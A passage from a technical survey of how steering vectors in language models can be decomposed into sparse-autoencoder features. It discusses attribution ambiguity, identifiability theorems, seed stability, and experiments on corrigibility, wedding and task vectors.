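where ‖Δz‖₁ is the ℓ1 size. If the range is narrow, every acceptable description credits the feature with about the same amount. If it includes zero, some acceptable description leaves the feature out.

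Linear programming computes the range when ε = 0. Write Δz = p − q, where p holds the increases and q the decreases, and solve

minimise p_i − q_i
subject to D(p − q) = v, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, Σ(p_j + q_j) ≤ B

then maximise the same expression. A positive error allowance still gives a linear programme if it limits each coordinate of DΔz − v separately, while limiting the vector's length gives a slightly more general convex problem. Each programme has 2m = 32,768 variables in the running example. Chen and colleagues were already solving programmes with 212,992 variables, though their dictionaries had special structure that made this faster. An edit with 500 features needs two programmes per feature, or 1,000 in all.

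For the edit D₂ in the plane, the ranges follow directly from the formula (t, 1 − t, t):

| Budget B | "Capital city" and "France" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.03 to 0.10 | 0.90 to 1.03 |
| 2 | −0.33 to 1 | 0 to 1.33 |
| 3 | −0.67 to 1.33 | −0.33 to 1.67 |

If a description can be up to 10% larger than the minimum size, "Paris" clearly accounts for most of the edit. At twice the minimum, a description can omit "Paris", and at three times the minimum, the coefficient on "Paris" can be either positive or negative. In the example with two pairs, every coefficient can be anywhere from 0 to 1 even at the minimum size.

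Tibshirani proposed this calculation for tied lasso solutions. In his test problem, variable 4 is the average of variables 2 and 3. One algorithm gave variable 4 a coefficient of 0.497 and another gave it zero, with equal error and equal ℓ1 size. The linear programmes gave coefficient ranges of 0.246 to 0.869 for variable 2, 0 to 0.623 for variable 3 and 0 to 1.247 for variable 4. Tibshirani calls variables 3 and 4 dispensable because some solution omits each of them, although no solution omits both. Tied lasso solutions also never give the same variable opposite signs, but this guarantee no longer holds once the budget exceeds the minimum.

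Biologists do much the same with metabolic networks, where balance equations leave the rates of many reactions undetermined. *Creation and analysis of biochemical constraint-based models* (2017) describes their method, flux variability analysis, which finds each reaction's smallest and largest possible rate. *FBApro* (2026) gives a version that allows solutions within a stated fraction of the optimum.

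Attribution ranges widen as lists grow, which matters for steering. If a list has k features with nearly perpendicular directions and coefficients of 1, the edit has length about √k, so leaving out one feature causes a relative error of about 1/√k. This error is about 16% for 40 features and 4.5% for 500. With an error allowance of 5%, an acceptable description can therefore leave out any one of the 500 features without replacing it.

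Requiring an exact sum does not prevent this if the budget is proportional to the size of the list. For random directions, the other features can reproduce D_i with a total ℓ1 size of about 0.8√(dm/(m − d)), which is 41 in the running example. Replacing one feature therefore adds at most about 40 to the size of the list, which doubles a 40-feature list but adds only 8% to a 500-feature list. A limit on the number of features would exclude this replacement, because it uses thousands of tiny coefficients. However, computing ranges under such a limit requires searching over sets of features, and no fast general method is known for that. Under either kind of allowance, a reader may be able to trust the broad composition of a long list but not any particular entry.

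### When the set of features is known

If the k < d candidate features are known and their directions are linearly independent, the null space no longer matters and least squares gives unique coefficients. A relative error in v can still produce a relative error up to κ times as large in the coefficients, where the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which these columns can stretch a coefficient vector.

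For random directions, κ depends mainly on the ratio of features to dimensions. Let γ now stand for that ratio, k/d. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, gives the stretching factors of a tall random matrix with N rows and n columns as between roughly √N − √n and √N + √n. With d rows, k columns and columns of length 1, these limits become 1 − √γ and 1 + √γ, so

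κ = (1 + √γ) / (1 − √γ)

This is the worst case over both the edit and the error. If the coefficients and the error are also random, the relative error grows by a factor of only about √(γ/(1 − γ)).

| γ | Features for d = 2,304 | κ | Factor for a random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1,152 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2,074 | 38 | 3 |

A 5% error in v thus typically becomes a 15% error in the coefficients at γ = 0.9, though in an unlucky case the resulting error could be larger than the coefficients themselves. The same is true of larger models at a given γ, since *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) proves that the average condition number of Gaussian random matrices stays bounded as they grow, provided γ tends to a limit below 1. When more than d features are changed, v does not determine the coefficients even if we know which features were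 changed. With 3,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, the null space has at least 696 dimensions.

Yap's longest list, with 595 features in 2,048 dimensions, would have κ = 3.3 if its directions were random. A much smaller set can have a similar κ if its directions overlap. The two corrigibility features with cosine −0.82 have κ = 3.2, about the same as 630 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and any list that includes both has a κ at least that large.

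### The researcher's own list

A researcher who builds an edit from a feature list already knows its coefficients. If they raised "capital city" and "France" by 1 and left "Paris" alone, then (1, 0, 1) correctly describes how they made the edit. But the model receives D₁ + D₃, which is the same vector as D₂. Every later layer computes the same result for either list, so no measurement on the steered model can reveal which one the researcher used. Whether the model processes the edit as "capital city" plus "France" is a separate question.

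A better version of the objection uses the result that a sum of 500 columns in general position almost certainly has no shorter exact description. The researcher's list is then special because it is the shortest, and anyone with v, D and enough computing power could find it without being told which features the researcher changed. However, this is a fact about v and D, and the model finished training before anyone fitted D to its activations. If the columns of D match directions that later layers use, the shortest list may also reflect how the model processes the edit, but showing this requires evidence about those layers.

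When one feature is clamped, the edit varies from token to token, but only in the multiple of D_i that the model receives. Every alternative description scales with that multiple, so the variation doesn't help the researcher choose between them.

Good steering results do not resolve this ambiguity either. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) steers with signed sums of directions from a dictionary of 192, and describes this as a test of whether a few directions can produce a useful edit. It says this does not establish that one naturally active feature represents one meaningful concept.

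The researcher can still use the original list to plan further edits. They can work out from it exactly how the vector will change if they drop "France", and then test the new vector.

### Several sparse codes for one activation

Nobody sets the coefficients of a contrastive vector or an ordinary activation, so we need a rule for choosing them. One argument, from an online forum, is that SAE explanations are therefore not well defined. It supposes a dictionary in which D₃ points along D₂ − αD₁ for some number α. In the plane, α = 1, and the activation D₁ + D₂ has the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The first reads as "capital city" and "Paris", the second as twice as much "capital city" plus "France". An SAE is supposed to choose codes by error and number of active features, but both codes reproduce the activation exactly with two positive coefficients. The ℓ1 rule would choose (1, 1, 0),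 but according to the argument, it is unclear why we should use ℓ1 rather than ℓ2. Using the encoder's code seems equally arbitrary, because another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce a different one.

The forum post gives a real example from an SAE for Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features. Three of its directions approximately satisfy the relation with α = 0.01. Based on their automatically generated labels, one code seems to describe symbols and the other seems to describe expressing inability. The small α weakens this evidence because it makes D₂ and D₃ nearly the same direction, so the example may mainly show that two near-duplicates received different labels.

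An exact tie between two codes of two features each also needs an unusual dictionary, one in which some four or fewer directions are linearly dependent (a spark of at most 4). This cannot happen in a layer with thousands of dimensions if the directions are in general position. But this argument does not cover approximate ties, which matter more because SAEs never reconstruct perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) also proves that for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that picks different features on some inputs.

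The ℓ1 rule can also be defended, because smaller coefficients are safer to interpret if features behave linearly only near ordinary activations. The forum post prefers description length, the number of bits needed to state which features are active and how strongly. If "capital city" usually has a coefficient near 1, a coefficient of 2 is more surprising and takes more bits to state, so this rule selects (1, 1, 0). Because the rule relies on the usual range of each coefficient, it would be less useful for choosing between descriptions of a strong edit if they all contain unusual values.

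Another response is to use fewer directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a very small SAE on steering vectors, on the grounds that a large dictionary becomes redundant when few features are expected. If the dictionary's columns are linearly independent, each edit in their span has exactly one description. But the choice of dictionary can still be ambiguous, since different sets of columns may reconstruct the same vectors. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly treats an SAE's features as a proposed coordinate system that researchers still have to test.

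For ordinary activations, the best reply is probably that feature labels already depend on how the encoder selects among the many codes that fit. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that an encoder's output is meaningful only insofar as this selection is consistent. A feature's label comes from the texts on which the encoder activates it, so the labels were not written for another code, even if that code fits the activation equally well. This is a reason to prefer the encoder's code when explaining an activation. It is a much weaker reason to trust the encoder on a steering vector, which is a difference between activations and not the kind of input the encoder was trained on.

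## How close trained dictionaries come to the conditions of the theorems

Researchers can test whether encoders select features consistently by training the same SAE twice on the same activations with different random seeds. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two such runs would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. Researchers can run this test without knowing which concepts the model uses. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because if two runs give different features for the same activation, at most one of them can have found the model's own features.

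### A stable dictionary is not enough

The impossibility theorem by Nelson and colleagues rests on a dictionary with k perpendicular feature directions and two extra ones. The extra two lie in the plane spanned by the last two perpendicular directions, each tilted away from one of them and towards the other. An encoder could write any point in that plane as a combination of either the original pair or the tilted pair, so two training runs could learn identical dictionaries and still produce different codes.

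This dictionary is an extreme case because all its remaining directions lie in the space spanned by the first k. It can only reconstruct data that lie close to that space, and no useful SAE for a language model has a dictionary like this. The theorem shows that we can't infer stable codes from a stable dictionary alone, but not how unstable the codes of real SAEs are.

### Checking only the sets that occur

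The ordinary RIP covers every set of 2k features, which is far too many sets to check. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate RIP that covers only sets arising from data. Each of these sets combines the features active in two randomly drawn activations. For every such set that occurs with positive probability, the dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every code that uses only features in the set.

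They then prove an identifiability theorem. Suppose two SAEs both satisfy the approximate RIP with some δ below 1, reconstruct activations accurately enough, and use their features in sufficiently varied combinations. Then their dictionaries and codes agree up to order, signs and an error that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. "Sufficiently varied" means, among other things, that any two features sometimes occur apart. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that another of the variety assumptions was too weak and fixed the theorem by using a stronger one.

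The theorem requires a reconstruction accuracy that real SAEs cannot reach. Its proof divides by the number of possible active sets, about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for k = 40 active features out of m = 4,096, and then raises the result to the 40th power. Taken literally, its constants require a reconstruction error below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the length of the largest activation, whereas the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained have errors of about 40% of an activation's length. The conclusion may still hold for real SAEs, but that has to be tested by experiment.

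### Interpreting the approximate-RIP score

To measure the property, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k features with the largest encoder outputs for an activation, before the encoder discards all but k. These include the features that came closest to being selected, so they should overlap more than two randomly pooled sets would. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the chosen directions, the score is

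average of (λᵢ − 1)²

Perpendicular directions score 0. The score also equals the sum of a feature's squared cosines with the other features, averaged over the set. For random directions, each squared cosine is 1/d on average, so 80 random directions in 768 dimensions should score about 79/768 = 0.10. Nelson and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on synthetic data built from 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs scored between 0.098 and 0.106.

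On activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model with d = 768, a standard top-k SAE scored 0.183. Its chosen features have a typical cosine of about 0.048 with one another, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Adding the score to the training loss as a penalty lowered it to 0.114, close to the value for random directions.

The square root of this score is only a lower bound on the RIP constant δ, because δ depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1, while the score averages over all of them. The bound is 0.43 for the standard SAE and 0.34 for the penalised one, and the true values are probably much higher. For 80 random directions, the square root of the score is 0.32, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.75, so δ is about 0.75. Even the lower bound for the standard SAE is above 0.41, the limit below which basis pursuit is guaranteed to find the sparsest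 list.

One pair of strongly overlapping directions barely changes the score. Among 80 otherwise perpendicular directions, two with a cosine of −0.82, like the corrigibility features, would add only 0.017. Two identical directions would add 0.025, although no one could then tell which of them an activation contains. The score can also be higher when there is little ambiguity. If all 80 directions had a cosine of 0.048 with one another, the score would be 0.18, but the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.95 and codes on that set would be very stable. Ambiguity comes only from small eigenvalues, while the score also depends on large ones. Computing the smallest eigenvalue of an 80 × 80 table would test for ambiguity more directly and take very little time.

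### Agreement between seeds

Nelson and colleagues compared runs by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one, according to the cosine between their directions. They then divided the number of paired features active in both SAEs by the number active in either. They calculated this ratio once with the codes from each SAE's encoder and once with codes that orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) found using the same dictionaries.

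| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Approximate-RIP score | Mean cosine of paired directions | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

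An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs of the standard SAE share about 23 of the 40 features they each report for an activation. AbsTopK keeps the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, and two of its runs share about 31 features. This is the largest improvement in the table, although the approximate-RIP score did not change. A likely reason for the improvement is that an SAE restricted to positive coefficients needs two nearly opposite directions to represent the two ends of one contrast, while AbsTopK needs only one.

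Adding the penalty lowered both the score and the encoder's overlap, which fell to about 28 features. But with OMP, the penalised dictionaries gave the most consistent codes, even though the dictionaries themselves agreed slightly less than before. So a better-conditioned dictionary seems to make codes easier to recover, although the one-pass encoder did not benefit in Pythia. In the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the encoder's overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

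The multistep encoder refines its code over five passes. On synthetic data from random directions, it raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. On Pythia, it had the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap of all, so accurate reconstruction did not ensure stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in different solutions.

In all four rows, the encoder's codes were more stable than OMP's. This supports using the encoder to describe ordinary activations. The result is less encouraging for steering vectors, because researchers often decompose them with a sparse search such as OMP rather than with the encoder. Even for ordinary activations, OMP's lists shared only about 20 to 26 of 40 features between seeds.

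### Overlap in the dictionary and among active features

A dictionary can contain many overlapping directions without its encoder using them together. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured overlap both across the whole dictionary and among the directions the encoder uses together, using the Babel function, Tropp's cumulative version of coherence. They compared standard SAEs with an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, which works like OMP but does not refit the earlier coefficients.

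On pretrained vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE had a more coherent dictionary than the standard SAEs, but the features it activated together overlapped less, because matching pursuit subtracts each chosen feature's contribution before it picks the next. The remainder is perpendicular to that feature's direction, so a near-duplicate of the feature gets a low reading. A standard encoder computes all its readings from the original activation, so two near-duplicates can both get high readings and enter the code.

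In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in a smaller experiment on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 features of which ten were active. Among the standard SAEs they compared in that experiment, the ReLU version, which keeps every positive reading, had the highest coherence and the top-k version the lowest, both across the whole dictionary and among the active features.

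The coherence of a whole dictionary can thus mislead researchers about the codes of ordinary activations. It is more relevant to edits, because a researcher who picks features by their labels bypasses the encoder and may well combine two near-duplicates that matching pursuit would not have selected together. An SAE that describes activations more cleanly could therefore be a worse source of directions for dense edits.

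### Dictionaries designed or assumed to meet a condition

Instead of measuring overlap after training, one can restrict it beforehand. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, allows each feature direction only r non-zero entries, at positions fixed at random before training. If every small set of features touches many different coordinates, its directions cannot cancel. Suppose any set of s ≤ 2k features touches at least (1 − η)rs coordinates, and let β be the largest entry in the dictionary divided by 1/√r, the size every entry would have if they were all equal. Mendoza-Smith proves that every code with up to k features is unique if

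2β²η < 1

The number of features this covers can grow in proportion to d, while guarantees based on coherence cover at most about √d/2 features.

None of the trained dictionaries that Mendoza-Smith checked met the condition. They had 4,096 features for the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. The failure is definite because the search for colliding features can only underestimate η. Much of the failure follows from counting entries. With k = 64 and r = 50, a set of 128 features has 6,400 non-zero entries in only 512 coordinates, so η is at least 0.92 and the condition fails for any β. With r = 7, η is at least 0.43, and the condition can hold only if β is below 1.08, which requires almost equal entries. Codes may still be unique when the condition fails, and Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for these SAEs.

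The setting with the sparsest directions, r = 7, comes closest to the guarantee but had the least interpretable features. Two language models rated how coherent the features' top examples were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 for an ordinary SAE, 3.7 with r = 200 and 2.8 with r = 7.

One study, *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does report that a trained dictionary satisfies the incoherence assumption of its theorem. The dictionary is an SAE with 2,048 features, trained on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to find directions for behaviours such as checking earlier steps. Under the theorem, the SAE recovers the true directions if k < c/μ for a universal constant c and certain other conditions hold. The paper concludes that its SAE is well within the limit on k but never gives a value for c.

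The proof implies that c is about 1/2. It separates active from inactive features by their dot products with the activation, which requires (2k − 1)μ < 1, the familiar coherence bound. For codes with ten active features, every pair of directions must therefore have an absolute cosine below 0.053. The proof also bounds interference as if all active coefficients were equally large. If the largest is ten times the smallest, the proof needs (2k − 1)μ < 0.1, or μ below about 0.005 for ten features. No dictionary with 2,048 directions in this model's 1,536 dimensions can meet that condition, because its μ cannot be below 0.013.

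The check is also somewhat circular. The assumption concerns the true directions, which nobody can observe, so Zhang and colleagues measured the cosines between the SAE's learned directions instead. They justify this by the SAE's low reconstruction error, but the earlier example with two pairs of directions showed that low error does not establish that the learned directions are the true ones. The learned directions are a good substitute only if the theorem's conclusion already holds.

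### Which features recur across seeds and sizes

Other work has compared SAEs directly to look for a canonical set of features. Neither *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) nor *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) found one.

Mendoza-Smith compared two ordinary SAEs for Pythia-70M that differed only in their seed and found that 68% of the features in one had no match in the other. The standard for a match was lenient, requiring only that at least a tenth of the tokens that activated either feature activated both. Short training may partly explain the result. These SAEs were trained on 200,000 activations, while Nelson and colleagues trained theirs on 512 million and found average cosines of about 0.8 or more between paired directions.

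Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for recurring features. Their uniqueness theorem assumes an exact dictionary of "atomic" features, so they also prove a result for SAEs too small to contain all of these features. Under assumptions about how features occur together, an SAE of size m with the right sparsity recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features that smaller SAEs recover and add rarer features. The guarantee is weak because it may cover few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number covered is √m times an unknown constant, and √m is only 64 for m = 4,096.

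In their experiments, many more features recurred. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When matches were based on correlated activations instead of similar directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions.

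The theory also explains why a general feature may disappear as SAEs grow. For words starting with "a", an SAE with 512 features had one direction for the whole group. An SAE with 2,048 features had separate directions for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", each mixed with some of the general "a" direction, and no feature was active on the whole group. At 131,072 features, the general feature reappeared alongside the specific ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes, so too strict a limit on the number of active features (k) seems to have caused much of the loss.

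Separating the mixtures also reduced overlap. Among 22 directions for two-letter prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. If this holds more widely, larger dictionaries could make edits to groups of related features less ambiguous, provided k is large enough.

These findings are compatible with the disagreement between seeds, because common features recur more often than rare ones, so two SAEs can share the common features and differ in the rare ones. The 70% figure also depends on a generous threshold. Directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 45° apart, and replacing one with the other in an edit of length 1 changes the edit by a vector of length 0.77. Features with the same label in two SAEs can therefore give different interventions. Peng and colleagues tested directions and single features, not whether two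 SAEs give the same complete code. They leave tests on the residual stream to later work, though researchers usually steer these activations, which language models pass from layer to layer.

### Why guarantees for activations do not cover edits

The features in an ordinary code occur together because some text produced the activation it encodes, but a researcher's edit can combine any features, including some that no text ever activates at once. The three directions in a plane from the earlier example, "capital city" at 0°, "Paris" at 60° and "France" at 120°, illustrate the difference.

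Suppose every activation contains exactly one of the three features. Two activations then involve at most two features, and any two of the directions are independent, so the approximate RIP holds with δ = 0.5. Every activation has a unique one-feature code, and the theorem by Nelson and colleagues implies that two SAEs with perfect reconstruction would agree on the dictionary and the codes, up to order and signs. But a researcher who raises "capital city" and "France" by one unit each adds exactly the "Paris" direction. This edit is ambiguous even though the activations meet all the conditions, because no activation contained "capital city" and "France" together.

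The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes more. Its lower RIP covers every set of 2K features, whether or not they occur together, so an edit with up to K features has only one description that uses K features or fewer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for edits with more than K features, as in the example, where K is 1 and the edit has two features. The SAEs of Peng and colleagues use 32 to 128 active features, whereas the dense edits described earlier change several hundred or more.

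Contrastive vectors are a partial exception. The difference between two ordinary activations involves only the features active in at least one of them, and the approximate RIP covers sets of this kind. If we know which features those are, their coefficients are stable. But ruling out a second pair of activations with the same difference means comparing four active sets, or up to 160 features at k = 40, and the approximate RIP covers only two active sets at a time. Averaging over the 340 prompt pairs in the corrigibility example involves up to 680 active sets.

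More data would not close this gap. Even if each of the 512 million activations used to train the Pythia SAEs had a different active set, they would cover only about one in 10⁸⁸ of the possible sets of 40 features. Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that their SAEs remain identifiable outside the training distribution, and a strong edit can push the model outside it.

For a particular edit, a researcher can at least check the listed features against one another. With 500 features, the check is to compute the smallest eigenvalue of a 500 × 500 table of their dot products. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.29. A value near zero would mean that the edit barely constrains some of the coefficients. A larger value would mean that the coefficients are stable for this list, but it would not rule out describing the same edit with a different list that includes features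 from the rest of the dictionary.

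## Experiments that break steering vectors into features

The quickest way to get a feature list for a steering vector is to run it through an SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. Mayne and colleagues showed that this can return nearly the same leading features whatever the vector is meant to do. Part of this problem comes from the encoder, and other methods avoid that part. The rest comes from overlap between feature directions, which affects every method.

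### A steering vector compared with zero

Mayne and colleagues took their corrigibility vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to free users, with an answer filled in. They took the activations at the answer letter in layer 14, where steering worked best. Their SAE had 16,384 features, with an average of 173 active at a time.

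They then ran a vector of zeros through the same encoder. Adding zero to an activation changes nothing, so the correct description is an empty list. But the encoder computes σ(Ev + b), and when v is zero, the bias b is still there and activates some features by itself. The table lists every feature in the top five for either vector, and most of the coefficients are almost the same:

| Feature | Coefficient for the corrigibility vector | Coefficient for the zero vector |
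|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | below 10.74 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | below 11.35 | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The corrigibility vector itself adds only 6 to the coefficient of feature 4888 and subtracts 1 from that of feature 7589. Of its five leading features, only 12695 gets most of its coefficient from the vector. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second each time.

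The encoder's bias matters so much partly because steering vectors are far shorter than activations, but making them longer does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a component regardless of the text, and this component is strongly negative along feature 4888. The bias cancels it, so the feature's value before the threshold is close to zero on average. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Multiplying the corrigibility vector by ten would therefore raise the coefficient of 4888 to about 149, with 60 from the vector and 89 from the bias.

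### How lowering one feature looks like raising another

Even an encoder without a bias would misdescribe the vector, because it cannot return negative coefficients. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should lower them, but the encoder gives them a coefficient of zero. Mayne and colleagues also ranked features by the size of their average difference between the two sets, and between 44 and 58 of the top 100 had negative differences in each of the seven behaviours.

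A share of about half is unsurprising, since swapping the two sets of prompts would reverse every sign. These counts show that the encoder leaves out about half of the features that might matter, but not how much the lowered features contribute to steering.

Leaving out a lowered feature can also make another feature appear in its place. An example with round numbers uses the corrigibility features 14004 and 3517, whose cosine is −0.82. Suppose feature 14004 has an average coefficient of 10 on the uncorrigible answers and 0 on the corrigible ones, while feature 3517 is at 0 on both. Subtracting the uncorrigible average from the corrigible one gives a vector of −10 along 14004. For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder has no bias and measures each feature by taking the dot product with its direction.

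The reading for 14004 is then −10, which the encoder replaces with zero. The reading for 3517 is (−10) × (−0.82) = 8.2, which the encoder keeps because it is positive. According to the resulting list, the vector raises 3517 by 8.2, although neither set of prompts activated that feature. When the decoder turns this list back into a vector, the result has 8.2 along 3517 and therefore −6.7 along 14004. The reconstruction could steer the model fairly well even though its label is wrong.

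Whether the label is wrong can depend on where the researcher adds the vector. If feature 14004 is at 10 on a token, adding the vector lowers it to 0 and 3517 stays off. If 14004 is already at 0, it cannot go lower, and 3517 rises from 0 to 8.2. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues conclude that both readings may be equally valid when the vector is considered without an activation. They leave open whether the model behaves differently in the two cases.

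### Whether the reconstructed vectors still steer

The earlier Google DeepMind experiments on GPT-2 XL provide some evidence that lowered features matter. Conmy and Nanda made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". They tested it at many strengths and measured how often the model used wedding words and how much its prediction loss rose on ordinary text.

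Conmy and Nanda first rebuilt the vector from the positive-prompt features they could interpret, such as two for the word "wedding" and one for plurals. This version was clearly worse than the original, partly because it left out features from the negative prompt. In a simpler set-up that started with the ten strongest features of the positive prompt at each position, subtracting the top three or five features found only on the negative prompt improved steering drastically. The first three seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

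In one case, removing features that looked irrelevant also made a steering vector work better. The wedding vector contained two features for spaces, only because the researchers had padded the shorter prompt with spaces, so they projected these two directions out of the original vector. This requires knowing only the two directions, so it works even without a correct list of the vector's other features.

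The results for task vectors were more discouraging. A task vector is the average activation on the arrow tokens in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding it at the arrow in a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. In Phi-3 Mini, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* found that SAE reconstructions of task vectors worked much worse than the originals. For translation from English to Spanish, the reconstruction lost almost all of the effect.

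The missing shared component probably does not explain this failure, because a task vector is an average of activations, not a difference between them. The post's hypothesis is that averaging over many prompts and tokens produces a vector unlike any the SAE has learned to encode. The reconstructions had about 100 active features, and most of the prominent ones had little to do with the task.

### Searching the dictionary without the encoder

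One remedy is to keep the dictionary and discard the encoder. Lewis Smith's companion to Conmy and Nanda's note does this with gradient pursuit, which works like orthogonal matching pursuit but replaces the least-squares refit with a single gradient step that is easier to run on GPUs. The method doesn't use the encoder's bias, but Smith's version sets negative coefficients to zero because he designed it for ordinary activations.

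Gradient pursuit did not work well on task vectors. In some of the Phi-3 Mini examples, about the first 30 features it picked were active on most text. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried it on Gemma 1 2B with targets of 5 and 20 features, and it could not preserve the task vectors' effect with a short list of features.

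A search that allows negative coefficients did better on image concepts. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images. They built each steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one image class from the average on another. They then searched an SAE dictionary of about 32,000 directions for a few features whose signed combination pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector. Fewer than 100 features gave a good approximation, while random vectors needed more. An approximation with only 20 features steered the model about as well as the original vector.

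Rajaram and colleagues also checked which images activated the features. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the class the vector steers towards, and features with negative coefficients were active on images of the other class. The search had used only the steering vector and the dictionary, so this result is better evidence for the list than the list's accuracy alone. A different list of 20 features might also pass the same check.

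Even with signed coefficients, a search can pick the wrong one of two overlapping features. The vector of −10 along feature 14004's direction has a dot product of −10 with that direction and 8.2 with feature 3517's, so a signed search correctly picks 14004. But if the rest of the edit adds 1 to both dot products, they become −9 and 9.2, and the search picks 3517 first. It may later add 14004 and reduce the coefficient of 3517, but not if it stops early.

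Smith's comparison of gradient pursuit with the encoder shows that the choice of method matters most for weak features. For one feature in an SAE with about 40 features active at a time, the two methods gave highly correlated coefficients when the feature was strongly present, but barely correlated ones when it was weak. An edit spread over hundreds of features may consist mostly of these weak, unreliable coefficients.

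### Tuning the coefficients on the task

Kharlapenko and colleagues instead chose coefficients by what the vector does. Their method, task vector cleaning, starts from the encoder's code for the task vector. It adds the decoded vector to prompts without examples, measures the model's loss on the correct answers, and adjusts the coefficients to minimise

loss on the answers + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

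The second term pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Across Phi-3 and three Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the effect on the loss. In the earlier Phi-3 Mini experiments, cleaning reduced the number of features from about 100 to between 8 and 15, and the cleaned vector often did the task better than the original.

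This can remove features that are active only because of the bias and do not help with the task. But *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* reports that the tuning is restricted to the features in the encoder's original code, so it cannot recover a feature that the encoder dropped for being negative. Starting from random coefficients did not work, which suggests that the final list depends on the starting point.

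Cleaning also showed that a feature's label is a poor guide to whether removing the feature will weaken the vector. Removing the space features from the wedding vector had helped, but some features that are active on most text survived the tuning, and removing those significantly weakened the vector.

A cleaned vector is a new vector, so its features do not necessarily explain the original. It often works better than the original, which suggests that the two differ in ways that matter. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* itself rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low, but one of its experiments suggests that the two vectors have something in common. When the researchers inserted a cleaned vector at layer 4 of Phi-3 Mini, 15 of the 25 strongest features in the resulting task vector at layer 18 were also among the 25 strongest in the ordinary task vector.

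Other evidence also supports the selected features. In Gemma 1 2B, 90% of the summed activation of the task features fell on arrow tokens, where the model has to start carrying out the task. When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with the features individually, most of them improved performance on one task or a few related ones. These results support the individual labels more than they support the claim that the list fully accounts for the task vector.

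### Subtracting the codes of the prompts

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the codes. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, which suit its bias, and the differences between the codes can be negative. In the corrigibility example, the subtraction lowers feature 14004 and leaves feature 3517 unchanged. It resolves the choice between the two features by using information about the prompts that the steering vector no longer contains.

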